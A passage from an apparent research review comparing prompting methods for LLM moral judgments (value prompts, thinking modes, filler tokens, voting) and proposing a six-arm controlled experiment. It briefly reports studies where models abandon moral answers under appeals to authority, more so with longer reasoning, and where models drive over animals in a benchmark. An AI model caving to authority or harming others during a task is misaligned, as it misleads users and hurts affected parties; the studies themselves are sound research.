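Here Value-Grounded beat Zero-Shot on every model, by 5.4 points on average. First-Principles gained 7.3 points, the same as in the 2025 study, although it lowered GPT-4.1's score. It was the best of the ten prompts for DeepSeek and the second best for Claude and Gemini. So the two benchmarks disagree less than their headline results suggest. Thomas and colleagues conclude that compact prompts, especially those with examples, offer the best trade-off, but in their results, value prompts raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on the other.

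Calibration follows the same pattern. On Scruples, the gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was smaller with Value-Grounded than with Zero-Shot for all four models, but on ETHICS it was larger for all four.

### Cheaper prompts that do as well

The gain on Scruples might have little to do with values. Another of the ten prompts, *Role Prompting*, tells the model that it is an ethics professor and asks for a concise answer. It averaged 55.7% with 860 tokens, compared with 52.7% for Value-Grounded and 54.6% for First-Principles, which used about twice as many. Role Prompting did benefit slightly from labels, because the researchers had each model acknowledge its role in about ten ways and kept the acknowledgment that scored best on development data.

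The plain instruction to think step by step averaged 46.8% on Scruples, slightly below Zero-Shot. But the models used only about 50 more tokens per case with it, so they can't have reasoned at much greater length. That makes it a poor control for a prompt that adds 1,300 tokens, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning in general. The next section examines whether extra computation explains gains like these.

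The best prompt on Scruples was Few-Shot-CoT, at 58.9%. Its solved examples come from the same dataset as the test cases, so it includes supervision. Gemini gained 25 points from it, far more than from any value prompt. When the researchers kept only examples in which either the post's author or the other party was to blame, Claude's score fell by 2.7 points. The examples probably teach models, among other things, when users of this forum answer "everybody" or "nobody", which is information that a list of values doesn't contain.

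### One value for every case

Thomas and colleagues also changed the value prompts in a way that makes them a weaker test of decomposition. In the 2025 study, the prompt included the value that came with each Value Kaleidoscope item. ETHICS and Scruples items don't come with values, so the newer prompts use "Conformity" for every case. For a white lie, the model would have to relate the lie to conformity, although honesty and kindness matter much more. The Value-Grounded prompt also lists Schwartz's other nine values, but neither prompt has the model choose the considerations that matter in the case, whereas Kaleido generates its own.

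The choice of value made a large difference in one check. Replacing "Conformity" with "Self-Direction" for Claude on Scruples lowered Value-Grounded from 60.7% to 54.1%, just below Zero-Shot's 54.6%. First-Principles fell by only 2.3 points and kept most of its lead over Zero-Shot. Conformity may suit Scruples unusually well, because the labels come from a forum's votes about whether people behaved as others expect. With 150 test cases, though, a fall of 6.6 points is only about ten cases.

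Value prompts also failed to make the models more sensitive to details. The researchers made small edits to 200 ETHICS items, and half of the edits reverse the right answer. In one, a narrator puts sugar in a woman's coffee instead of shampoo. A model that lists what is at stake ought to notice that the harm is gone. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on the edited items was 92.4% with Zero-Shot, 90.5% with First-Principles and 88.0% with Value-Grounded. Accuracy fell 4.5 points from the original items to the edited ones with Zero-Shot and 6.4 points with Value-Grounded.

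### How firm are these numbers?

The number of test cases varied by prompt. On ETHICS, three of the models were tested on 1,700 cases with Zero-Shot, 300 with Value-Grounded and 100 with Thought-Experiment, and Claude was tested on half as many. On Scruples, the 95% confidence interval for a single model's Value-Grounded score is about 6 points either way, or 8 for Claude, so most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance.

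The averages are more reliable. Value-Grounded's loss on ETHICS and its gain on Scruples are both at least three times their standard errors, provided that the smaller samples were no easier or harder than the larger ones. The researchers' significance tests avoid this assumption by comparing prompts on shared cases. But the tests they report for ETHICS and Scruples compare compact prompts with Thought-Experiment and a self-correction prompt, not Value-Grounded with Zero-Shot.

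Each model also answered each case only once, so the confidence intervals account for the sampling of cases but not for variation in a model's answers to the same case.

### Weak models or hard cases?

Value prompts helped in the first study and hurt on ETHICS in the second, perhaps because weaker models need the help and stronger ones don't. Chakraborty and colleagues tested mostly small open models, while the other team tested much stronger ones.

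The results don't fit this guess well. In the 2025 study, the three largest models gained 0.7 points from first-principles prompts on Value Kaleidoscope, from a baseline of about 76%, and 9.4 points on the deontology items, from a baseline of 64%. Both results come from the same models, so model strength can't explain the difference.

Both teams tested Llama 3.3 70B, so its results are even more informative. On the easy ETHICS cases it scored 91.4% with Zero-Shot and 88.5% with *Plan-and-Solve*, a two-stage prompt that has the model plan before answering. On Scruples, the same change of prompt raised its score from 23.1% to 42.4%. On the hard deontology items, the Schwartz + care ethics prompt raised its score from 64.3% to 75.9%. Extra steps therefore improved accuracy on the two sets where the model was often wrong, but reduced it on the easy cases, where the model was already right over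 90% of the time. The newer study didn't try its value prompts on Llama, so this comparison shows the effect of added steps in general, not of value prompts specifically.

Simple arithmetic shows why the starting point matters. Let *a* be the accuracy of direct prediction, *f* the share of wrong answers that the longer prompt fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = f × (1 − a) − b × a

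When *a* is 92%, there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. Suppose that Schwartz + care ethics always fixes 20% of the wrong answers and breaks 6% of the right ones. These two rates are invented to fit the results:

| Test | Direct accuracy (%) | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS commonsense, 2026 study | 92.2 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Average of four datasets, 2025 study | 62.4 | +3.8 | +3.7 |
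| Scruples, 2026 study | 47.3 | +7.7 | +5.4 |

At these rates, the prompt would help whenever direct accuracy is below 77%. The prediction for Scruples is probably too high because it has five labels, so a changed answer can move from one wrong label to another. A good fit is weak evidence when two rates are chosen to match only three results, and the fit is looser for single datasets. Still, it shows that a prompt that changes answers at the same two rates everywhere could produce both the loss and the gains. A team with paired answers could measure the rates directly by counting how many answers changed in each direction.

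Thought-Experiment doesn't fit this account. It lost 18 points on Scruples and 10 on ETHICS, although there were fewer right answers to lose on Scruples, so it must turn a larger share of right answers into wrong ones when the stories are long. Perhaps the counterfactual questions introduce possibilities that aren't in the story, and the summaries then include them as part of the case.

### Length, labels and parsing

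Difficulty predicts the gains from value prompts better than length does. Long stories could give a model more to work through, which might explain why value prompts help on Scruples, but accuracy also rose on short items. First principles raised it by 8.6 points on the deontology items, which are as short as the commonsense ones. It also rose on Value Kaleidoscope, where situations can be as brief as "removing a tumor".

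The number of labels doesn't explain the different results either, since all four datasets in the 2025 study have two. The balance between labels may matter more. On Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3.2 3B tended to answer "support", the more common label. When prompted with first principles, it recognized more of the opposing values and fewer of the supporting ones. Some of the gain for a model like this may come from correcting a bias toward one label, which label calibration could do without any reasoning.

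The last possible explanation is parsing, the step in which a program extracts the label from the model's text. Thomas and colleagues used a fixed search pattern and acknowledge that it is more likely to fail on long answers. They don't report how often it failed, but Gemini's 15.4% with Thought-Experiment on Scruples is impossible if all 100 cases counted. At most 91 could have counted, with 14 right. So Thomas and colleagues apparently left unreadable answers out of the score. If so, those answers didn't lower Thought-Experiment's accuracy directly, though the remaining answers may not be typical. Morlat and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have counted unreadable answers as matches in their direct-prompting scores.

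A program could misread a model's answer because the Value-Grounded prompt asks for a label twice, after the Schwartz analysis and again at the end. If the label changes after the care ethics analysis, a program that takes the first one would record the wrong answer. The 2025 prompt also asks for two labels. Thomas and colleagues have released their outputs, so anyone could check how often the two labels differ and which one the program picked.

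## Is it the structure or the extra computation?

A prompt like Value-Grounded tells the model what to consider, but it also makes the model write hundreds of extra tokens before it answers. Kaleido and COMETH make structure and computation even harder to separate, since both take dozens of steps where a direct predictor takes one. Extra tokens don't guarantee better verdicts, and Thomas and colleagues got their worst results from some of their longest prompts. But when a pipeline does beat a direct answer, the extra computation could be the whole reason.

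### Five models with thinking on and off

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they reason in writing before they answer. Switching it on adds computation without telling the model which values to consider. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compares five models with thinking on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so with thinking off they were close to predicting it directly.

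Thinking hardly changed how much the five models agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

With thinking off, the five models were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split on the other 21. The disputed scenarios included pushing a man off a footbridge, harmless taboo acts, torturing someone to find a bomb, and autonomous weapons. On these 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed with thinking off, and 6.7 agreed with it on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The p-value was 0.026, which would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the paper.

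Part of this rise could be an artefact of how Madur chose the 21 scenarios. On each, at least one model dissented with thinking off, and some of those dissents may have been one-off answers that would disappear on a second run in the same mode. On the other 79 scenarios, the models were unanimous with thinking off, so agreement could only fall, and on four of them one model dissented with thinking on. Across all 100 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from about 9.0 to 9.1. A second run with thinking off would show how much of the change is noise. Probably not all of it is, because no model in either mode varied its verdict across its three answers on more than seven scenarios.

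The models also did very different amounts of thinking:

| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts changed by thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Claude could use up to 1,024 tokens but used only 33, about two sentences, so we can learn little from its result about the effect of long reasoning. Gemini still did a minimal amount of thinking on its "off" setting. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed more than Gemini while using a sixth as many tokens. Five models are also too few to establish a trend.

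These percentages add up to about 25 changed verdicts out of 500. Four were on unanimous scenarios, so the other 21 or so must have been on disputed ones. Thinking therefore changed about 20% of verdicts on the disputed scenarios and 1% on the unanimous ones.

None of this measures accuracy, because Madur wrote the scenarios and collected no human labels for them. If four models approve of an act that most people condemn, and thinking leads the fifth to approve too, the number of agreeing pairs rises from six to ten while accuracy falls. The models' training data also probably included many discussions of footbridge and trolley problems, so some of their agreement may come from memorizing the same textbooks.

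Madur also reports that thinking made three of the models more consistent when a detail such as a person's nationality or religion changed. DeepSeek improved the most, with the number of inconsistent sets of scenarios falling from three to one out of ten.

### Reasoning models and human judgments

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares 75 model configurations with people. Those with extended reasoning were closer to human preferences than others of the same size, especially among small models. The paper's estimates imply that reasoning shortens the distance from human preferences by about 31% at one billion parameters and 10% at 100 billion, if the analysis measures size in billions of parameters, as seems likely.

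That is a substantial effect for small models. But many of the reasoning models were trained differently from the standard ones and also had more tokens to use, and the study didn't match the two groups on computation. The distance also compares only average preferences, not verdicts on individual cases.

Reasoning doesn't make verdicts much more stable either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model gave the same verdict under three prompt formats. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 67.8% without reasoning to 69.2% with it, and for DeepSeek's models it rose from 58.6% to 61.3%.

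Reasoning can make a model easier to mislead. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether models abandon their moral answers when the prompt invokes a moral authority. On one measure of giving in, GPT-4o scored 10.0% at baseline, 32.1% with a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56.0% on a subset of trials where it could reason at length. Presumably the model used the extra reasoning to find arguments for the authority's position. A long pipeline could fail similarly if an early step lists a bad consideration and later steps elaborate on it.

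### Meaningless dots

Thinking adds content as well as computation, because the model reads its own reasoning before it answers. An experimenter can add computation alone by inserting *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation at each token and can use the results at later tokens, so the dots allow more computation without adding any reasoning to the text.

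Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a row of meaningless dots before the answer can improve a model's accuracy. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list of digit strings contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 15, 23 and 72 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On hard versions of the problem, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them it failed, even after five times as many training steps.

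The dots helped because the model could split the problem into independent parts. It could add one pair of strings at one dot and another pair at the next, then look for a third string that completes any of the sums. But it learned to do this only from training examples that spelled out the independent sums. When each step of the worked solutions depended on the previous one, the model didn't learn to use the dots.

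In 2024, ordinary language models seemed unable to use filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. A researcher at the time could reasonably have assumed that a pipeline's extra tokens help only through their content.

That assumption no longer holds for large recent models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave filler to models that had not been specially trained to use it. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy without and with filler.

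| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Give a letter of a name the model must recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect on these tasks, presumably because the model had not yet seen the question. The effect isn't universal, as Qwen 3 gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. Brauer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

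The researchers then examined the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When asked to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the models represented the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the researchers copied the internal state at the dots from one question into a second, the second question's answer shifted towards the first's. So the models were using the dots to calculate, not just responding to an unusual prompt.

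This matters for moral pipelines because a weighted sum over considerations also splits into independent parts. Kaleido's score for honesty doesn't depend on its score for kindness, so a model could work out both during a row of dots and combine them at the end. Part of a pipeline's gain might then come from the extra positions for calculation, regardless of what the written list contains. Nobody seems to have tested filler on moral verdicts, though. Every task in the table has a definite number or letter to find, and a model may have nothing comparable to calculate when it decides whether a lie was kind enough to excuse.

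### Where written reasoning helps

To find out which tasks benefit from written reasoning, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

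Their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. Reasoning made little or no difference on datasets about common sense, including one about everyday social situations, which is probably the closest of the 20 to moral judgment.

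Sprague and colleagues don't count even the 0.7 points as a success for reasoning, because reasoning uses more computation. They suggest that a fair comparison would give direct answering as much computation, for instance by combining answers to several prompts.

The Moral Scenarios set in MMLU looks like an exception, since published results on it show large gains from reasoning. Sprague and colleagues attribute these gains to the format, in which each item requires the model to judge two separate scenarios at once. A model that judges each scenario correctly 80% of the time would get both right only 64% of the time if its errors were independent. Writing the verdicts one at a time could help the model keep track of them, which would raise the score without improving either judgment.

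The evidence on Moral Scenarios is mixed. In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) found that asking a model to think step by step lowered accuracy by about 4%. Their own method, an early form of the Thought-Experiment prompt, raised accuracy by 9 to 16% over other prompts without examples. They credit the counterfactual questions for this gain, but their method also makes the model write much more than it does when answering directly.

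Another of Sprague's experiments separates a plan from its execution, much as a pipeline separates a list of considerations from the formula. Models wrote a plan for each problem, as either a program or a set of logical statements. They then answered directly from the plan, worked through it in writing, or passed it to a separate program that calculated the answer. For many datasets and models, the plan alone produced little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped more, and passing it to the separate program usually helped most.

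A calculator multiplies 12 by 4 more reliably than a language model does, but that doesn't mean a moral formula should outperform the model's own verdict. There is no agreed procedure for combining honesty with kindness, as there is for multiplication, so a formula can be calculated correctly and still be the wrong formula. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, gives another reason for caution, because models' scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning largely failed to predict how well they did on it.

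### Equal budgets and majority votes

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate reasoning methods with a simple one under the same limits on computation. The simple method, *self-consistency*, has the model reason through the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In the main comparison, each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. One of the elaborate methods had six copies of the model debate for three rounds. Another had the model criticize and revise its own answer up to nine times.

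With equal budgets, the simple vote matched or beat the elaborate methods on most datasets, which covered mathematics, common sense and questions that combine several facts. Structure helped in two cases. On HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-fact questions, planning before answering did better than plain reasoning when both used voting. GPT-4 also did much better on an arithmetic puzzle when it explored and pruned a tree of partial solutions, although the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse with this method. Structure can therefore improve results beyond what the extra computation does, but many published gains shrink or disappear when the baseline gets the same budget.

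Wang and colleagues also explain that voting works when the model is more likely than not to answer a question correctly. Suppose a model has a fixed 60% chance of answering a particular two-label question correctly each time. The majority of 21 independent answers is then right 83% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 17% of the time, so voting makes the model less accurate on that question.

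For moral verdicts, taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same prompt may help very little. In Madur's study, the models varied their verdicts on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. When two of three answers to a scenario are right, a randomly picked answer is right two thirds of the time and the majority is always right, so voting adds a third of a percentage point to accuracy over the 100 scenarios. Even if the majority were right on all seven, the total gain would be only 2.3 points. A serious voting baseline would therefore need more varied answers, for example from sampled reasoning or from rewording the case, as Delphi Hybrid does.

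### The nearest thing to a matched moral test

No published study seems to match computation across conditions and also measure whether moral verdicts agree with human labels. The closest is *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models act on their own moral judgments when the situation pressures them not to. In one condition, the model reasons about what is at stake before choosing an action. In the control condition, it has the same 512-token budget but restates the situation in detail without evaluating it.

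Moral reasoning moved the models' choices further towards their own judgments than the restatement did. On one model, OLMo-3, the reasoning fitted within the budget only 8% of the time, so the researchers usually had to cut it off and force a choice. When they cut off the restatement in the same way, the probability of choosing the action that violates the norm was still 0.112 lower with moral reasoning. The gap was 0.320 in another of the paper's comparisons, and only 64 tokens of moral reasoning lowered the probability by 0.205.

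For these models, the content of the tokens mattered as well as their number. That is encouraging for structured prompts, but the models reasoned in free form, without separate scores or a formula. The study also measures whether a model acts on its own judgment, which it could do perfectly even if that judgment differed from everyone else's.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also separates the effect of what a model reasons from the effect of how much it reasons. It uses 285 prompts in which a model can put protecting one party ahead of comparing the consequences. Inserting a passage of reasoning in favour of protection made models more likely to choose it. Having models think more had no uniform effect, and several chose protection less often.

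The effects of structure and extra computation can depend on each other. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models can pay to avoid driving over animals. When the prompt included a moral instruction, switching off reasoning raised the share of animals killed from 4.5% to 94.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.4% to 60.9% for GPT-5 mini. Without the instruction, the models killed more than 90% of the animals even with reasoning on, and switching it off added at most 8 percentage points. Reasoning made a large difference only when the prompt gave the model a moral consideration to reason about. If verdicts work the same way, testing a list of considerations and extra reasoning separately won't show their combined effect.

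### A test with six arms

An experimenter could separate these explanations by running one model on the same labelled cases in six ways:

| Arm | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|
| A: direct answer | The model answers in one short call |
| B: free reasoning | The model reasons as it likes, up to the pipeline's token budget, then answers |
| C: majority vote | The model answers repeatedly until it has used the same budget, and the commonest verdict wins |
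| D: full pipeline | The model lists and scores considerations, and a formula produces the verdict |
| E: list without formula | The model reads D's list and scores, then gives the verdict itself |
| F: wrong list | The model does the same with a list and scores from another case |

B minus A measures how much the model gains from extra computation without instructions on how to use it. That gain also includes any effect of the reasoning's content, so a version of B with filler tokens in place of reasoning would isolate the effect of computation better. C uses the same budget in another way. If B, the filler version and C all do about as well as D, the pipeline's particular steps have no special value for accuracy.

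E minus B measures the benefit of imposing a structure, because the model uses about the same number of tokens in both arms but in E uses them to write a scored list. The difference may understate what considerations contribute, since the model may already supply some structure of its own. For example, a model that reasons freely about a white lie will surely mention honesty.

E minus F measures how much the content of the list matters. In F, the model might judge the white lie after reading about punctuality and the right to healthcare. If E and F score the same, the list's content isn't affecting the score. If F scores below B, the wrong list is lowering the score, and E minus F exaggerates how much the right list helps because part of the gap comes from that drop.

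D minus E measures the effect of the formula, because the two arms have identical lists and scores and differ only in whether the formula or the model turns them into a verdict. The formula could do better because it applies the same weights every time, or because the wording of the case affects it less. The model could do better if it accounts for honesty and trust being nearly the same objection, or for consent changing the meaning of everything else on the list.

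These differences add up to the pipeline's total lead over the direct answer: D − A = (B − A) + (E − B) + (D − E). If the structure helps but the formula hurts, the two effects could cancel, and an experiment with only A and D would then show no effect from decomposition. Sorensen and colleagues' one-pass version of Kaleido doesn't settle the matter, since they compared lists rather than verdicts.

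### What counts as the same budget?

Matching the two methods' computation is difficult. Suppose a description and its instructions take 150 tokens, and a direct answer takes 5. A pipeline uses 100 tokens to list ten considerations. It then makes twenty calls, two for each consideration, to score relevance and valence. Each call processes the 150 tokens again and produces a 5-token answer.

| Tokens | Direct answer | Pipeline |
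|---|---|---|
| Read | 150 | 3,150 |
| Written | 5 | 200 |
| Total | 155 | 3,350 |

Free reasoning in arm B gets 200 tokens, about two paragraphs, if only written tokens count, and more than 3,000 if all tokens count. That larger budget would also allow 21 direct answers in arm C, or about seven answers with 300 tokens of reasoning each. Wang and colleagues favour counting all tokens, which seems right here because most of the pipeline's work is rereading. An experimenter could also report both versions and check whether the conclusion changes.

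The model also has to use its reasoning budget, and Claude's 33 tokens show that it may not. Effort settings are no more dependable, at least for OpenAI's o3-mini. In a pilot test for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, o3-mini's setting didn't meaningfully control how deeply it reasoned.

*S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of decisions based on images, video and other input, uses a stricter method. The model writes one long thought without knowing its budget. The researchers cut the thought at a fixed number of tokens, insert the marker that ends thinking, and read off the probability of each label. This controls the token count exactly, but cutting a model off mid-argument may make arm B look worse than it should. The format alone can also lower accuracy. On images and video, some models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with an empty thought than with thinking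 switched off. One could instead let the model finish its reasoning in arm B, record how many tokens it used, and give the other arms the same average.

### An invented result

Suppose the experimenter runs the test on 1,000 cases. The direct answer (A) is right on 780 of them, free reasoning (B) on 803 and the full pipeline (D) on 810. The pipeline leads the direct answer by 3 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

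All the arms judge the same cases, so the right tool is *McNemar's test*, which Thomas and colleagues used to compare their prompts. It ignores the cases that both systems get right and those that both get wrong, because these don't favour either. If the two systems are equally good, the remaining cases should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

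χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of cases that only the first system gets right, and *c* is the number only the second gets right. If the systems were equally good, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time.

| Comparison | Only D right | Only the other right | D's lead | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D against A | 80 | 50 | 3.0 points | 6.92 | 0.009 |
| D against B | 62 | 55 | 0.7 points | 0.42 | 0.5 |

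Comparing the pipeline with the direct answer gives 30² / 130 = 6.92. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two were equally good, so the pipeline's gain over the direct answer is probably real. Comparing it with free reasoning gives 7² / 117 = 0.42, and two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The experiment gives no evidence that the pipeline's structure and formula caused the gain, since most of it also appears when the model reasons freely with the same number of tokens.

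Structure may still help, despite the p-value of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the pipeline's lead over free reasoning runs from about −1.4 to +2.8 points, so the decomposition could account for almost the entire 3-point gain. If the true lead were 0.7 points and the systems disagreed at the same rate, the experimenter would need about 19,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. A true lead of 2 points would require about 2,300. Many datasets in this literature are far too small for that, including MoralExceptQA, which has 148 stories.

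To tell whether the structure helps, a study has to test the pipeline against free reasoning, because testing each only against the direct answer can mislead. Suppose free reasoning alone is right on 83 cases and the direct answer alone on 60. Then χ² is 3.70 and p is 0.054, just short of significance. A careless paper could report that the pipeline significantly improves accuracy and free reasoning doesn't, and credit the structure, even though the two differ by seven cases in 1,000.

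Six arms make 15 possible pairs, and testing them all makes a false positive more likely. The experimenter should therefore name the important comparisons beforehand and correct for their number. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Under it, the pipeline's lead over the direct answer would be significant with five tests but would narrowly miss with six.

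### The same human labels for every arm

Even if every arm used exactly the same number of tokens, the test would be unfair if one arm had learned more from people. Suppose the experimenter uses 500 labelled cases to fit the pipeline's weights and set the width of its neutral band, while the other arms get only an instruction. Any advantage for the pipeline could then come entirely from the labels, as it could in COMETH's comparison with direct prompting.

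Every arm should therefore get the same 500 cases, though each may use them differently. The experimenter could use them to fit the pipeline's weights, and to fit a small label-calibration model to the label probabilities from the direct answer, free reasoning and both list arms. For the majority vote, the input could be each label's share of the votes. If one arm gets solved examples in its prompt, the others should get them too, and the tokens should count towards the budget.

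Labels can also influence the pipeline through engineering choices such as prompt wording. If a team tries 30 wordings for the pipeline's prompt and keeps the one that scores best on labelled cases, the wording carries information about those labels. For a fair comparison, the team should also try 30 wordings for the free-reasoning prompt and choose among them the same way. The final 1,000 cases must not be used for any fitting or choosing, including deciding which considerations to list.
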